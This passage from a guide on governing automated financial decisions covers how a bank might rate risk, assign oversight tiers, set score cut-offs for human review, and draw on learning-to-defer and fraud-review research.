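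The legal limits come after the rating because they can only increase human involvement in a decision. Automating a decision may be unwise even when the law allows it.

### Nine criteria

**Severity** is the worst harm that one wrong decision could plausibly do. A wrong quote for travel insurance costs a customer a few pounds, but wrongly refusing a life-insurance claim could cause a widow to lose her home.

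**Likelihood of error** is the share of decisions that the system would get wrong. It is tempting to multiply the two and rank everything by expected loss:

expected loss = number of decisions × share that are wrong × average harm from a wrong one

Severity needs its own score because expected loss doesn't show how large a single loss could be. If the bank makes 10,000 personal-loan decisions a month, gets 2% wrong and loses £1,500 on each mistake, it loses £300,000 a month. A single £40 million loan with a 0.75% chance of total loss has the same expected loss. But the bank can absorb 200 small mistakes a month and learn from them, while it would probably learn nothing from the large loan until it lost the £40 million.

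**Reversibility** depends on what the bank can still undo when it discovers a mistake. It can release a declined card payment within a minute, but it can't easily recover a transfer that has already passed through three foreign accounts.

The **number of people affected** and the **correlation of errors** are related, but a firm should rate them separately. A badly worded marketing email may reach 200,000 customers and do little harm to any of them. Errors are correlated when one cause produces many of them at once. For example, if a payroll-data supplier changed its file format, a bank's model might begin to read weekly pay as monthly pay. The model would then refuse every applicant paid by the week, because they would seem to earn about a quarter of their real income.

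Another criterion is **whether anyone ever finds out if the decision was right**. A bank that lends to someone who can't repay finds out when the payments stop, but a bank that refuses someone who would have repaid never finds out, because there is no loan to watch. A system can wrongly refuse applicants for years while all its performance reports look good.

**Explainability** matters more for decisions that the firm will have to explain in detail. An applicant refused a loan may be entitled to specific reasons, while a customer whose card payment fails mostly wants it to work. The Reserve Bank of India's draft calls for more explainability where a model drives material decisions or significantly affects customers. Where a bank can't fully explain a model, the draft suggests safeguards, including corroborating the model's outputs before anyone uses them.

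**Vulnerable customers** are people who are easier to harm because of illness, bereavement, debt or some other circumstance. Some kinds of decision affect them far more often than others. Life insurance claims, for example, usually come from people who have just lost a relative, and requests for payment holidays usually come from people who are short of money.

The last criterion, **time available**, is the only one that doesn't measure danger. A card payment happens too quickly for a person to review it, however serious a mistake would be. In such cases the firm can often choose a milder action. For example, the system can decline one payment and text the customer on its own, and leave an analyst to decide whether to freeze the whole account.

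### What the published methods measure

No published method uses all nine criteria. The simplest is in Singapore's Model AI Governance Framework, a voluntary guide for all industries. The Infocomm Media Development Authority and the Personal Data Protection Commission published its second edition in January 2020. Firms rate the probability and severity of harm as high or low, which gives a matrix of four cells, and then choose between a human in the loop, a human supervising and no human involvement. In the framework's example, an online shop can recommend groceries without human involvement because a poor suggestion does little harm. The matrix would help a bank least when one rating is high and the other is low. Closing a money-laundering alert and making a large company loan both combine high severity with fairly low probability, and the framework leaves the choice of oversight in such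 cases to the firm. It mentions reversibility and the feasibility of human involvement as further considerations.

MAS proposed three dimensions in its 2025 draft, which built on a 2024 review of AI use at key banks, according to its press release on Mondo Visione. Chambers' *Fintech 2026* defines them as follows:

- Impact is the potential consequence if the AI fails or someone misuses it.
- Complexity arises from the technology, its novelty or the data.
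- Reliance is the degree of human involvement or oversight in the process that the AI supports.

Raters could easily read the third dimension, reliance, as either the absence of a human or the importance of the decision. Waystone's *WCS Consultation MAS Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management* (2026) describes it as "mission-critical decisions, customer outcomes", which is much closer to impact. A bank that followed this reading would count a decision's importance twice and hardly count the absence of a human.

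A rater can use the examples in the final guidelines of October 2026 as fixed points, asking whether a new use is more like proofreading emails or underwriting insurance. The Straits Times also puts designing marketing materials at the low end, where a ban on entering confidential information may be enough control. Credit decisions and underwriting are at the high end because a mistake or bias may unfairly deny someone a financial product. Most of a bank's difficult decisions lie between these two ends.

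Model complexity has caused the most argument. ASIFMA (2026), a trade association for Asia's financial markets, told MAS that risk comes from how a firm uses AI, how much it relies on it and its potential impact, "not from model complexity alone". It urged caution about making complexity a primary factor in the rating. The Reserve Bank of India's draft says that low complexity should not disproportionately reduce the rating of a highly material model. A five-line rule that refuses a loan to anyone with less than a year at their current address is easy to understand, but it could still shut out thousands of good borrowers.

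A complex model is more likely to contain errors that nobody notices, which is a good reason to raise its scores for likelihood and explainability. But complexity does not directly harm anyone, so a large language model that proofreads emails can stay at the bottom of the scale.

### A matrix for loans and fraud

One of the few methods that leads directly to a type of oversight comes from Kandikatla and Radeljić (2025), in *AI and Human Oversight*. They rate two things. Influence is how much weight the AI's output carries compared with other evidence. Consequence covers how severe the harm from a wrong decision would be, how probable it is and whether anyone could detect the error before the harm occurs. The two ratings combine as follows:

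| | Low consequence | Medium consequence | High consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| **High influence** | Medium | Medium-high | High |
| **Medium influence** | Low-medium | Medium | Medium-high |
| **Low influence** | Low | Low-medium | Medium |

High-risk decisions call for a human in command, who holds primary authority while the AI only supports the decision. Medium and medium-high risk decisions call for a human in the loop. Low to medium risk decisions need only a human on the loop, so a firm with a "medium" result may choose to have a human either in the loop or on the loop.

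The paper rates bank-loan approval as high on both counts and assigns it to a human in command. It describes a loan officer or risk manager who reviews the AI's recommendations, considers circumstances such as a recent job change, and approves or overrides them. The officer can also pause the system if she finds systematic bias. Apart from the power to pause, this role fits the review tier, not the human-decided tier. Elsewhere the paper says that credit approval typically requires a human in the loop. A bank should therefore follow the paper's description of the officer's work rather than its "human in command" label.

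Fraud detection is assigned to a human on the loop, because monitoring can reduce the risk without slowing operations. This is sensible, but it doesn't follow from the matrix. A fraud model that blocks payments by itself has high influence. If a wrongly blocked payment has even medium consequences, the result is medium-high, which requires a person to approve each block. The need for speed justifies the exception, but the matrix doesn't include speed as a factor.

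Rating influence is also somewhat circular, because careful review by people can reduce the oversight required. If officers weigh payslips and rent records alongside the score, the model's influence on a loan falls from high to medium, the risk falls to medium-high, and the prescribed oversight relaxes from a human in command to a human in the loop. The Singaporean dimension of reliance, as Chambers defines it, could have the same effect. Rating the decision as if the system acted alone, and considering people only afterwards, when assigning the tier, avoids this problem.

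### Why an average hides the worst score

If a firm combines a system's scores by averaging them, which is most people's first instinct, anyone can lower the rating by adding criteria on which the system is harmless. Suppose a system scores 1, 1, 1 and 3 on four criteria, where 3 is the worst. The average is 1.5, halfway between low and medium. Adding a fifth criterion on which the system scores 1 lowers the average to 1.4, although the system is just as dangerous as before.

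Liu, Saxena and Asthana (2026), in *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)*, reject averaging for this reason. They score AI agents from 1 to 3 on twelve dimensions, including autonomy, reversibility, data sensitivity and "blast radius", meaning how widely a failure could do harm. An agent is in the high tier if it scores 3 on any dimension or is fully autonomous. In their example, a decision-support tool averages 1.42, below the 1.5 boundary between low and medium, but rates as high because some such tools handle regulated clinical or financial data and so score 3 for data sensitivity.

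The average is meant to separate medium risk from low, but it can't change any result, so a firm that adopts the method can leave it out. An agent is low-risk only if every score is 1, any 2 makes it at least medium, and the average can't reach 1.5 without a 2 or a 3.

One objection to this method is that a single high score can push almost any agent into a higher tier. Liu and colleagues apply it to seven typical kinds of agent and rate four as high, three as medium and none as low. Even a tool that only suggests code to a programmer rates as medium. They accept that such a strict rule might discourage useful products, and mention the voice technology that Britain's National Health Service adopted despite its high-risk features. But they argue that harmless properties, however many, should not offset a dangerous one, and that an early warning gives developers time to build safeguards.

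Their reply is a good argument against averaging, but it doesn't help a bank that finds nearly all its decisions in the top group. If "high" meant that a person must review each case, reviewers would get so many files that they would soon stop reading them. The method avoids this problem because its high tier instead requires controls such as outside validation, continuous monitoring and perhaps the board's approval before launch. A bank can apply all of these to a system that still acts alone.

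So the rating and the tier need separate rules. The highest score should determine how closely the firm examines the system. To assign the tier, the firm can then check whether it has a control for each score of 3 that works without anyone seeing the case first. If it has tested controls for all of them, the decision may stay in the automated tier. If any score of 3 has no such control, the decision needs a person.

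### Six decisions

The table applies this rule to six decisions at the invented bank and its insurance arm. The loans in the second and third columns are personal loans of up to £10,000, the claim is for £600 of damage from a burst pipe, and the company wants £40 million. The scores are illustrative, and a higher score is always worse. Time has no score because it shows only whether a review is possible.

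| | Block a card payment | Approve a small loan | Refuse a small loan | Close a money-laundering alert | Pay a claim | Make a company loan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severity | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| Likelihood of error | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Difficulty of reversal | 1 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| People affected | 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Correlated errors | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Right answer stays hidden | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
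| Difficulty of explanation | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Vulnerable customers | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| *Average* | *2.00* | *1.75* | *2.13* | *2.25* | *1.75* | *1.88* |
| Time available | Under a second | Minutes to days | Minutes to days | Days | Days | Weeks |
| **Tier** | Automated | Automated | Review | Review | Automated | Human-decided |

The £40 million loan looks safer than declining a card payment if we average the scores. Using the highest score instead would put every decision except the insurance claim in the top group. We can't assign tiers sensibly from either number without also asking the question about controls.

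**The card block** scores 3 on three counts. A fraud model may stop several genuine payments for each fraudulent one, it handles a huge number of payments, and a fault would repeat across all of them. But the customer can confirm the payment by text and try again, and an alarm can alert staff if the share of declined payments jumps. Neither control requires anyone to review the block beforehand. These controls wouldn't be enough for freezing an account, which should have its own entry on the list.

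**Approving a small loan** scores a 3 only for correlated errors. The bank can limit the damage by capping how much the system lends each day and setting an alarm for unusual approval rates. Bad approvals also become apparent over time, and the bank has a strong reason to look for them because it loses money on them.

**Refusing the same loan** requires an officer's review, even though the same model scores the application. Suppose that 200 of the 3,000 people refused each month would have repaid without trouble. They don't appear in default statistics, most never complain, and the bank loses only the interest it would have earned. A cap or an alarm could reveal a sudden change, but not a steady mistake that has been there since launch. An officer who reads the files can find some of these people. At 12 minutes each, reviewing the refusals takes 600 hours a month, compared with 2,000 hours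 for reviewing every application.

**Closing a money-laundering alert** should always require an analyst's approval, because a system with a low error rate can still miss every case that matters. If monitoring software raises 1,000 alerts a month and 20 deserve a report to the authorities, a system that closed all 1,000 would be right 98% of the time but miss all 20. The bank also rarely learns which closures were wrong, it can't safely ask the customer, and criminals who discover what the system misses will do more of it. The system can escalate an alert by itself, since an unnecessary escalation takes only some of an analyst's time. Whether to report a suspicion is a separate decision, which British law gives to a nominated officer.

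**Paying the claim** is the easiest of the six to automate. The insurer can bear the loss if it wrongly pays £600, and automatic payment gets the customer a plumber sooner. Fraudsters could learn how large a claim the system pays without review, so the insurer should send a random selection of small claims to an adjuster. Refusing or reducing a claim belongs in the review tier, for much the same reasons as refusing a loan.

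**The company loan** clearly needs a person, but two questions help in choosing between review and a fully human decision. The first is whether the system has most of the facts that matter. Here it doesn't, because much depends on the builder's order book and the owner's record. The second is whether the bank has too many cases to decide them without a recommendation. It could hardly do so for the 3,000 refusals it reviews each month, but a committee that sees five large loans a month can. Working without one also avoids the risk that a machine's opinion, read first, will shape the whole discussion.

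### When raters disagree

Another competent rater could fill in the table differently. A debt adviser might think the worst mistake in personal lending is an approval that pushes a family further into debt. She would score approval 3 for severity and for vulnerable customers, and would want a person to check affordability before the money is paid out. A lending manager might automate the many refusals that need no judgement because the applicant is under 18 or has already failed an identity check. Both views are reasonable, and together they would reverse the table by sending approvals to review and automating some refusals.

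Published scores are also unstable. Liu and colleagues describe transaction agents as systems that execute purchases, payments and claims, but give the typical one a 1 for "action authority". Their scale reserves 1 for systems that only read or advise, and gives 3 for full authority to execute transactions. A stricter rater would move the agent from medium to high. They call subjective scoring a primary limitation of the method.

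A bank can reduce such disagreement by defining each score in money or time, for example by giving severity a 3 whenever a mistake could cost a customer more than a month's income. Two people from different departments should rate each decision separately before they compare notes, since people in a joint meeting tend to settle on whatever the most senior person says first. When the scores differ, the two raters have often imagined different cases. The lending manager was thinking of applicants under 18 and the debt adviser of families with four credit cards, so it is best to split the entry. If they still disagree about how often the system is wrong, the bank can keep the decision in the review tier for a few months while it counts the errors.

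### The written record

Under the Reserve Bank of India's draft, a model inventory should include each model's owner, developers, validators and approvers, its risk tier and intended use, the other models it depends on or feeds, and the main findings from testing. In Singapore, the final MAS guidelines call for details of the approved uses, the training data and the people accountable, according to The Straits Times. Both inventories list systems, but a tiered scheme also needs a register of decisions, because one model can support several. The bank's default model, for example, supports both approvals and refusals, which belong in different tiers, so an inventory with a single tier for each model would put one of them in the wrong tier.

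For small-loan refusals, the register might list the head of personal lending as owner and review as the tier. The reason could read: "Wrong refusals leave no trace in our data, and we have no automatic control that finds them. An officer reads each file before the refusal takes effect." The entry should also include what would justify a change, such as a six-month trial in which officers overturned fewer than one refusal in 200 and an independent check of the same files found that the officers had missed almost no wrong refusals.

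The owner has to be one person with the authority to change the tier and stop the system. A committee can approve the entry, but the owner must be able to act without calling a meeting if refusals double on a Friday afternoon.

Ratings also go out of date. The Reserve Bank of India's draft calls for a review of every model's tier at least once a year, and Liu and colleagues recommend reassessing an agent whenever its capabilities, tools or setting change. Commercial changes should also prompt a reassessment. If the bank raises its limit for automatic approvals from £10,000 to £25,000, the model and its error rate may stay the same, but a mistake can do two and a half times as much damage. The owner should rate the decision again before the new limit takes effect.

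## Setting the cut-offs for individual cases

The invented bank's register puts approving a small loan in the automated tier and refusing one in the review tier. The bank doesn't yet know which decision a new application will lead to, so it sorts applications by the model's score, the estimated probability that the applicant will default. Below the lower cut-off, the system approves the loan. Between the cut-offs, in the review band, an officer decides. Above the upper cut-off, a review would cost more than it saves because it would so rarely change the refusal.

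The bank can calculate both cut-offs from the costs of a bad approval, a wrong refusal and a review, and the share of the error cost that reviewers remove. In the illustration, a bad approval costs £4,000, mostly money the borrower never repays. A wrong refusal costs £400 in lost interest. A review costs £20, which covers 12 minutes of the officer's time and her share of the overheads.

### Checking that the score is a probability

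A score is **calibrated** if it matches how often the event happens. Of 1,000 applicants whom a calibrated model scores at 5%, about 50 default. A model can rank applicants well without being calibrated. If it gave everyone half their true probability of default, their order would stay the same and a test of ranking would not detect the error, but every cut-off would fall at twice the intended probability.

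Suppose the bank built its model in years of low unemployment, and applicants with a score of 0.8% now default at a rate of 2.4%. With a lower cut-off of 1%, the system approves all of them without review. Each carries an expected loss of £96, half of which an officer could remove with a review costing £20. If the model instead overestimates risk, the review band fills with safe applicants, and officers spend their time confirming approvals.

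To check calibration, the bank groups past loans by score and compares the predicted default rate in each group with the actual one. The average gap is called the expected calibration error. In *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints*, Alves, Leitão and colleagues (2024) measured it for fraud classifiers at Feedzai, a company that makes fraud-detection software. The average gap ranged from 1.1 to 4.8 percentage points across six scenarios, on data weighted by the cost of errors. A gap of four points would hardly matter at a cut-off of 50%, but it would make a cut-off of 1% useless. The bank should therefore check the groups next to its cut-offs rather than rely on the average.

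High scores are harder to check because the bank has no repayment record for people it refused. It can buy data on how they repaid other lenders, or approve a few of them at random and accept the losses.

### When a review is worth its cost

Let p be the probability of default. If the bank approves the loan, its expected error cost is £4,000 × p. If it refuses, the expected error cost is £400 × (1 − p), since the refusal is a mistake only if the applicant would have repaid. With no reviewers, the bank should choose whichever is smaller. The two are equal at:

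p = 400 ÷ (400 + 4,000) = 9.1%

Because one default costs the bank as much as ten lost customers, it approves applicants whose chance of default is below 9.1% and refuses those above it. It therefore refuses someone with a 10% chance of default, even though nine in ten such people would repay.

The same formula can also show what relative costs an existing cut-off implies. In *FiFAR*, a benchmark for fraud review, Alves, Sampaio and colleagues (2023) set their model's cut-off at 5.1% so that it would flag only 5% of honest applicants. Using a relation they credit to the computer scientist Charles Elkan, they calculated that this cut-off made one missed fraud as costly as turning away about 19 honest people. Similarly, a lender that has always approved applicants with up to a 20% risk of default can calculate that it treats a bad approval as only four times as costly as a wrong refusal.

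The next step is to let the system pass a case on. Chow (1970), in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, worked out the best rule for a pattern-recognition system that may reject a case instead of classifying it. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* sets out a version in which every rejection carries a fixed loss, and the system should reject a case whenever the expected loss from deciding it is higher. Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, state the rule more briefly: if the loss is 1 for an error and c for a rejection, the system should decide only when it is at least 1 − c confident.

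Rejecting a case, which sends it to an officer to read, costs the bank £20. Approving it without review has an expected cost of £4,000 × p, which exceeds £20 when p is above 0.5%. Refusing it without review has an expected cost of £400 × (1 − p), which exceeds £20 when p is below 95%. Officers would therefore have to read every case with p between 0.5% and 95%.

The band is so wide because a fixed cost of £20 assumes that the officer then always gets the answer right. To do that she would have to know the future. She can notice that an applicant has counted a one-off bonus as salary, but she can't foresee his redundancy next spring. The rule therefore has to count only the errors that review removes:

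review the case if (share of expected error cost removed) × (expected error cost) > cost of review

If review removes half the expected error cost, the lower cut-off is p = 1%, where half of £4,000 × p equals the £20 cost of a review. The upper cut-off is p = 90%, where half of £400 × (1 − p) equals £20. An applicant at 3% has an expected error cost of £120, so a review saves £60 and is worth its £20 cost. At 0.6%, a review would save £12, which is less than it costs.

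This share is lower than the catch rate because officers also reverse correct recommendations. Suppose they catch 60% of wrong recommendations but reverse 5% of correct ones. For an applicant with a 2% risk of default, catching bad approvals saves an average of £48 and turning away good borrowers loses about £20, which leaves £28. Solving for both cut-offs gives a band from about 1.7% to 50%. The upper cut-off falls so far because reversing a correct refusal loses £4,000, ten times the £400 gained by reversing a wrong one. To set its upper cut-off, a bank has to measure both how often its officers miss wrong recommendations and how often they reverse correct ones.

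Chow's rule also depends on calibrated scores. *Multiple Reject Thresholds* argues that the rule does not give the best balance between errors and rejections when the estimated probabilities contain errors. It proposes a separate threshold for each class of answer, and reports better results on remote-sensing images. The bank already has separate cut-offs for approvals and refusals, so it can adjust one alone if the model is calibrated at low scores but unreliable at high ones.

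### When there are too few reviewers

Suppose that the band from 1% to 90% holds 40% of applications, or 4,000 a month, and the officers have time for 1,500. The bank should rank the files by the value of a review and have officers read the top 1,500, because reading them in order of arrival would waste much of the officers' time. The value of a review rises from £20 at a default probability of 1% to about £182 at 9.1%, where the model's recommendation switches from approval to refusal, and then falls back to £20 at 90%.

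Suppose reviewing the last file on that list saves £100. The review costs £20, and the other £80 is the **shadow price** of an officer's time, which is what the bank would gain from one more review. Requiring every review to save at least £100 moves the cut-offs to 5% and 50%, and this narrower band holds 15% of applications.

| Assumption | A review must save | Lower cut-off | Upper cut-off | Applications reviewed each month |
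|---|---|---|---|---|
| No review | – | 9.1% | 9.1% | None |
| Perfect reviewers | £20 | 0.5% | 95% | Over 4,000 |
| Review removes half the error cost | £20 | 1% | 90% | 4,000 |
| Officers catch 60% of wrong recommendations and reverse 5% of right ones | £20 | 1.7% | 50% | 1,500 to 4,000 |
| Review removes half the error cost, shadow price of £80 | £100 | 5% | 50% | 1,500 |

A positive shadow price means that hiring more reviewers would save the bank more than it costs, provided that the new reviewers are as good as the present ones and cost no more per file. Each of the 2,500 applications that drop out of the band would have saved between £20 and £100 if an officer had read it. Extra staff could therefore save the bank up to £200,000 a month after their own cost, depending on where in that range the files fall. When the officers can read all 4,000, the shadow price is zero and the bank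 should stop hiring. Until then, the band is narrow because of a staff shortage, and a manager who describes it as the bank's appetite for risk is mistaken.

Wu, Kher and Smyth (2026), in *Learning to Assign Prediction Tasks to Agents with Capacity Constraints*, prove that the best way to share out limited capacity is to give each person or model a penalty (a shadow price) and assign each task to whoever has the highest expected performance after subtracting it. A bank doesn't need to know the penalties in advance, because the method sets them using a counter that tracks each reviewer's load. If officers should get 15% of applications, their counter rises by 0.85 whenever they get one and falls by 0.15 whenever they don't, but never below zero. The higher the counter, the larger the penalty for sending them the next application.

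The tests used medical images, exam questions and a bank's customer records, among other data. The method made fewer errors than random assignment at every capacity tested. The bank records concerned who would open a term deposit, and two models stood in for the competing decision-makers. The method also assumes that the right answer is known right after each decision, but a loan may take a year to go bad.

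A monthly average hides busy days. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues, 2026) adds the cost of waiting. Every file in the queue delays the ones behind it, so the paper's cut-off changes with the backlog. Suppose officers finish one file an hour and each waiting file costs the bank £2 an hour in applicants who give up. By the paper's formula, clearing ten waiting files costs £110 in delay and clearing eleven costs £132. The eleventh file therefore adds £22 in delay to the £20 cost of its review, even if nobody else applies. If review removes half the error cost, the band at that moment runs from 2.1% to 79%.

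Adjusting the cut-offs to reviewers' workload makes economic sense, but two identical applicants could be treated differently because one applied when reviewers were less busy. A bank that promised its regulator consistent decisions may prefer to keep the cut-offs fixed and pay reviewers overtime.

### What the formula leaves out

**The size of the loan** changes the lower cut-off. If a bad approval loses the bank 40% of the sum lent, the £4,000 loss is for a £10,000 loan. On a £2,000 loan the loss is £800, and the lower cut-off rises to 5%. On a £25,000 loan the loss is £10,000, and the cut-off falls to 0.4%. The bank can calculate a cut-off for each loan size. It also needs to set an amount above which a person checks the file whatever the score, because nobody can tell a true probability of 0.2% from one of 0.6% with much confidence.

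Automatic refusal may be unlawful, or the bank may have chosen to forbid it. The invented bank's register requires an officer to read all 3,000 refusals a month. Suppose 500 of them score above 90%. At 95%, the midpoint of that range, a review costs £20 and saves £10, so reading these files loses about £5,000 a month. That is a fair price for finding wrong refusals. But if the officers can read only 1,500 files a month, the refusals alone would take twice the time they have and leave nobody to review doubtful approvals. The bank must then hire more officers or change the register, rather than keep the rule and let officers skim the files.

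The £400 covers only the bank's lost interest, not the applicant's loss. A person wrongly refused may borrow elsewhere at three times the rate. If the bank valued that harm at another £400, its cut-off without review would rise from 9.1% to 16.7%. Counting the harm to borrowers who can't repay would lower it.

Groups of applicants with the same score can default at very different rates. Suppose people with a predicted default risk of 3% actually default at 2% if their employer pays them monthly and 4% if weekly. If the two groups are the same size, the score looks perfectly calibrated, but it overstates the risk for monthly-paid applicants.

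Adding reviewers doesn't reliably make error rates more equal between groups. In the FiFAR benchmark, the fraud model's false alarm rate for honest customers in one age group was a third of the rate in the other. When Alves and colleagues used the model's score to send doubtful cases to a mixed pool of simulated analysts, the ratio fell to about 0.3, which is slightly less equal. In Mozannar and Sontag's test on detecting offensive tweets, the classifier wrongly flagged tweets in African-American English more often than other tweets, with a gap of 0.226 between the two rates. A simulated reviewer had a gap of only 0.03, but when the more confident of the two decided each case, the gap grew to 0.449. With a different reviewer, who made more mistakes on the other tweets, it shrank to 0.151.

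The bank has to count wrong refusals by group at the end of the whole process, because testing the model and the officers separately isn't enough. If it finds a gap between groups, it should take legal advice before giving protected groups their own cut-offs, since separate cut-offs may themselves be unlawful discrimination.

Averages hide **rare large losses**. A gang that learns which applications the model approves could submit 300 of them, each with a score of 0.4%. The formula would put the expected loss on each at £16, so none would go to an officer, and together they would cost £1.2 million. Stopping this with the daily cap on automatic lending costs less than widening the review band.

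A model can give an unusual case a confident score. A woman who has just returned from 20 years abroad has no missed payments on her British credit file because she has made no British payments. A model that has rarely seen such a file may score her at 0.4%. The cut-offs flag doubtful cases only if they get middling scores, so they would miss hers. The bank needs a separate check that sends a file to a person if important fields are empty or values lie outside the range in the training data. Officers should also read a random sample of automatic approvals, which can reveal kinds of unusual case that nobody thought to check for.

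### Learning to defer

The review band is set as if all officers were interchangeable and equally useful at every score. But one officer may be very good with self-employed applicants, while another mostly repeats the model's mistakes. A file that is hard for the model may be just as hard for every officer, in which case the £20 spent on review is wasted.

**Learning to defer** means training a model to choose, case by case, between its own answer and a person's. Mozannar and Sontag derive a rule that gives the case to the expert if she is at least as likely as the model to be right. Suppose the model is 70% likely to be right about a café owner's application. The officer should decide if she is 85% likely to be right, but if she is only 60% likely, the model should decide, even though its answer is doubtful.

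To train such a system, they add "defer" as one more possible output. The training data contain the correct answer and the expert's answer for each case. Training always pushes the model towards the correct answer, and also towards deferring if the expert was right. In use, the system chooses the output with the highest score. They prove that minimising their training objective over all possible models leads to the rule above. An adjustable weight can focus the model on cases that the expert gets wrong.

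They compared this with the simpler method of estimating the model's and the expert's confidence separately and picking whichever is higher. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten categories, they simulated experts who knew some categories perfectly and guessed at the rest. Their method was about one percentage point more accurate on average. The advantage was larger with little training data. With 2,000 training images, their method reached 70.1% accuracy, compared with 62.3% for the simpler one.

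Another test used an expert simulated from real people's labels, who was right 95.2% of the time. The combined system reached 96.3% accuracy, against 95.1% for the confidence method, but it passed 48% of the images to the expert, against about 21% for the confidence method. This basic version puts no cost on the expert's time, so the model defers often. The framework allows a cost for each deferral, and a lender would want to include the £20 and the shadow price in it.

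### Two tests on fraud review

Feedzai's FiFAR is the closest work to banking. It uses a million synthetic bank account applications, generated from anonymised real ones, and 50 simulated fraud analysts. The analysts differ in skill, in how much they follow the model's score and in how unfairly they treat older customers. Alves and colleagues ran 300 scenarios with different workloads and absences.

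The plain method resembles a review band. It declines the 5% of cases with the highest scores, assigns the next-highest to analysts at random until the analysts have no time left, and accepts the rest. Two more complex methods predict each analyst's mistakes and choose the analyst accordingly. With a mixed pool of analysts, the plain method cut the cost of errors by 16% to 19% compared with the model alone, while the complex methods cut it by 14% to 17%. The complex methods usually did better than the plain one only when all the analysts shared one simple habit, such as following the model closely. Fraud is rare, so the training data may have held too few examples of analysts catching or missing it to predict their mistakes well.

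Feedzai's later method, DeCCaF, did better. It works in three steps:

1. A classifier estimates the probability that each application is fraudulent.
2. A second model estimates how likely each analyst is to be right about it. The training data need only one analyst's decision per case, which is what a real fraud department has.
3. A solver assigns the whole batch at once to minimise expected cost, within each analyst's limit for the day.

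Alves and colleagues tested DeCCaF with teams of nine simulated analysts and reported that it cut the cost of errors by an average of 8.4%. It clearly beat the best earlier method in five of six scenarios. In one typical scenario, the classifier alone cost 4.58 units per 100 alerts. Sharing the alerts at random among the classifier and the analysts cost 4.0, the earlier method 3.63 and DeCCaF 3.4. So involving people, even at random, achieved about half of DeCCaF's saving. In the sixth scenario, the predictions of who would be right were worse than chance, and DeCCaF did no better than random assignment.

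These results are encouraging, but they come from simulated analysts, who don't get tired, change jobs or learn that the system sends them only the worst files. Alves and colleagues also warn that if the best analyst gets all the hardest cases, her error rate will rise and her annual review may suffer. They suggest giving every analyst some random cases, which also supplies clean data for retraining.

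They also oppose Mozannar and Sontag's approach of training the classifier and the deferral rule together. A classifier trained to give little weight to the cases people usually handle will do badly on them when those people are away. A bank that wants its model to keep working when staff are out during a flu outbreak therefore has a strong reason to train the two separately.

The invented bank should probably start with a plain review band and record which officer decided each file. DeCCaF learned from about 2,900 decisions per analyst. With six officers sharing 4,000 reviews a month, the bank would have that many decisions per officer in four to five months, but it would need much longer to learn which approvals went bad.

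### Later work

Some research since 2025 has sought stronger guarantees. *Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing* (2025) extends the theory to several experts and points out that earlier training objectives could miss an error-free division of work even when the chosen type of model could represent one. Pearson (2024) notes the more practical problem that learning to defer struggles when new cases differ from the training data, so the woman back from abroad would be difficult here too. Montreuil works on this in *Towards Robust Human–AI Decision-Making via Learning-to-Defer*, and also on inputs designed to send a case to the wrong place, which could let a fraudster avoid the best analyst instead of having to fool her.

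*Learning When to Automate* (2026) treats automation and staffing as one problem. A firm can spend more on a chatbot so that it resolves more requests, or spend less and let the human queue grow, and the cheapest mix depends on the type of task. *The Confidence Gate Theorem* (2026) looks at systems that pass doubtful cases to another automated step instead of a person. A lender could do this before paying for a review. For an applicant at 4%, the system might ask for a second payslip and score the file again, which costs pennies and may take the file out of the band.

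### Scores from language models

A model that predicts loan defaults produces a number that the bank can compare with repayments. When a language model reads payslips, its output is text, including any statement of its confidence. The bank can treat "I am 95% certain" as a probability only if about 95% of such answers are right, so it has to count how many are correct.

Saketos and colleagues mainly measure confidence by agreement instead of using the confidence a model states. The model answers the same question several times, and the size of the largest group of matching answers sets the confidence level. They warn that neither high confidence nor agreement guarantees a correct answer, so their method treats the level as a label with unknown accuracy and estimates that accuracy from experts' checks. The method could use stated confidence as a label in the same way.

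Suppose the bank's model reads an applicant's monthly income five times. Officers check 400 files in which all five readings agreed and find 392 correct, an accuracy of 98%. Where only three readings agreed, the accuracy is 70%. If a misread income costs the bank £300 on average and officers always correct it, a check saves an average of £6 in the first group and £90 in the second. If each check costs £20, checking is worthwhile only in the second group.

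When the system accepts an answer, nobody checks it, so the bank doesn't learn whether it was right. A few lucky results early on could lead the system to stop checking a level whose accuracy is actually poor, and nobody would discover the mistake. Saketos and colleagues avoid this by using a cautious estimate, the lowest accuracy that still fits the evidence. This estimate starts at zero, so the method tends to send answers to the experts until enough checks have accumulated.

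The method was tested with Qwen language models on mathematics problems and medical exam questions, on the assumption that the experts were always right. Payslips may be harder in one respect, because the model can repeat the same mistake each time it reads one. For example, it may mistake weekly pay for monthly pay five times out of five. Asking it a sixth time probably wouldn't catch the error, but comparing the figure with the applicant's bank statement would.

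## Running decisions without prior review

With a lower cut-off of 1%, the invented bank's system approves about 5,500 of its 10,000 monthly loan applications before any employee has seen them. The controls on those loans have to work before the system launches, inside the system, or after the bank pays out the money.

### What firms already automate

Firms commonly automate four kinds of decision without prior human review. Fraud models decline card payments. Lenders' systems approve small consumer loans. Payment-screening software compares the names on a transfer with sanctions lists and releases the transfer if nothing matches. Order routers choose where and when to carry out an instruction to buy or sell shares, and how to split it up.

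This automation often covers only part of the process. Screening software releases clean payments by itself, but an analyst reviews possible matches. A trading house can forbid AI to decide trades and still execute every order automatically, because an order router doesn't choose which shares to buy.

Upstart is an American lender whose models assess borrowers for more than 100 banks and credit unions. Its *Form 10-Q/A* (2026) reports that 91% of loans were automated in the first half of 2026, compared with 92% a year earlier. In November, Upstart (2026) reported a record 574,089 loans for the third quarter and described more than 90% of its loans as fully automated. A personal loan counts as automated if Upstart's staff do no work on it between the first rate request and the payout. Car and home loans count once the system has approved them, because some jurisdictions require a person to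 act before the payout.

The 91% is a share of loans made, and only 19.2% of rate requests in that half-year became loans. The 91% figure doesn't show whether the other requests ended because a system refused the customer, an employee refused the customer, or the customer went elsewhere.

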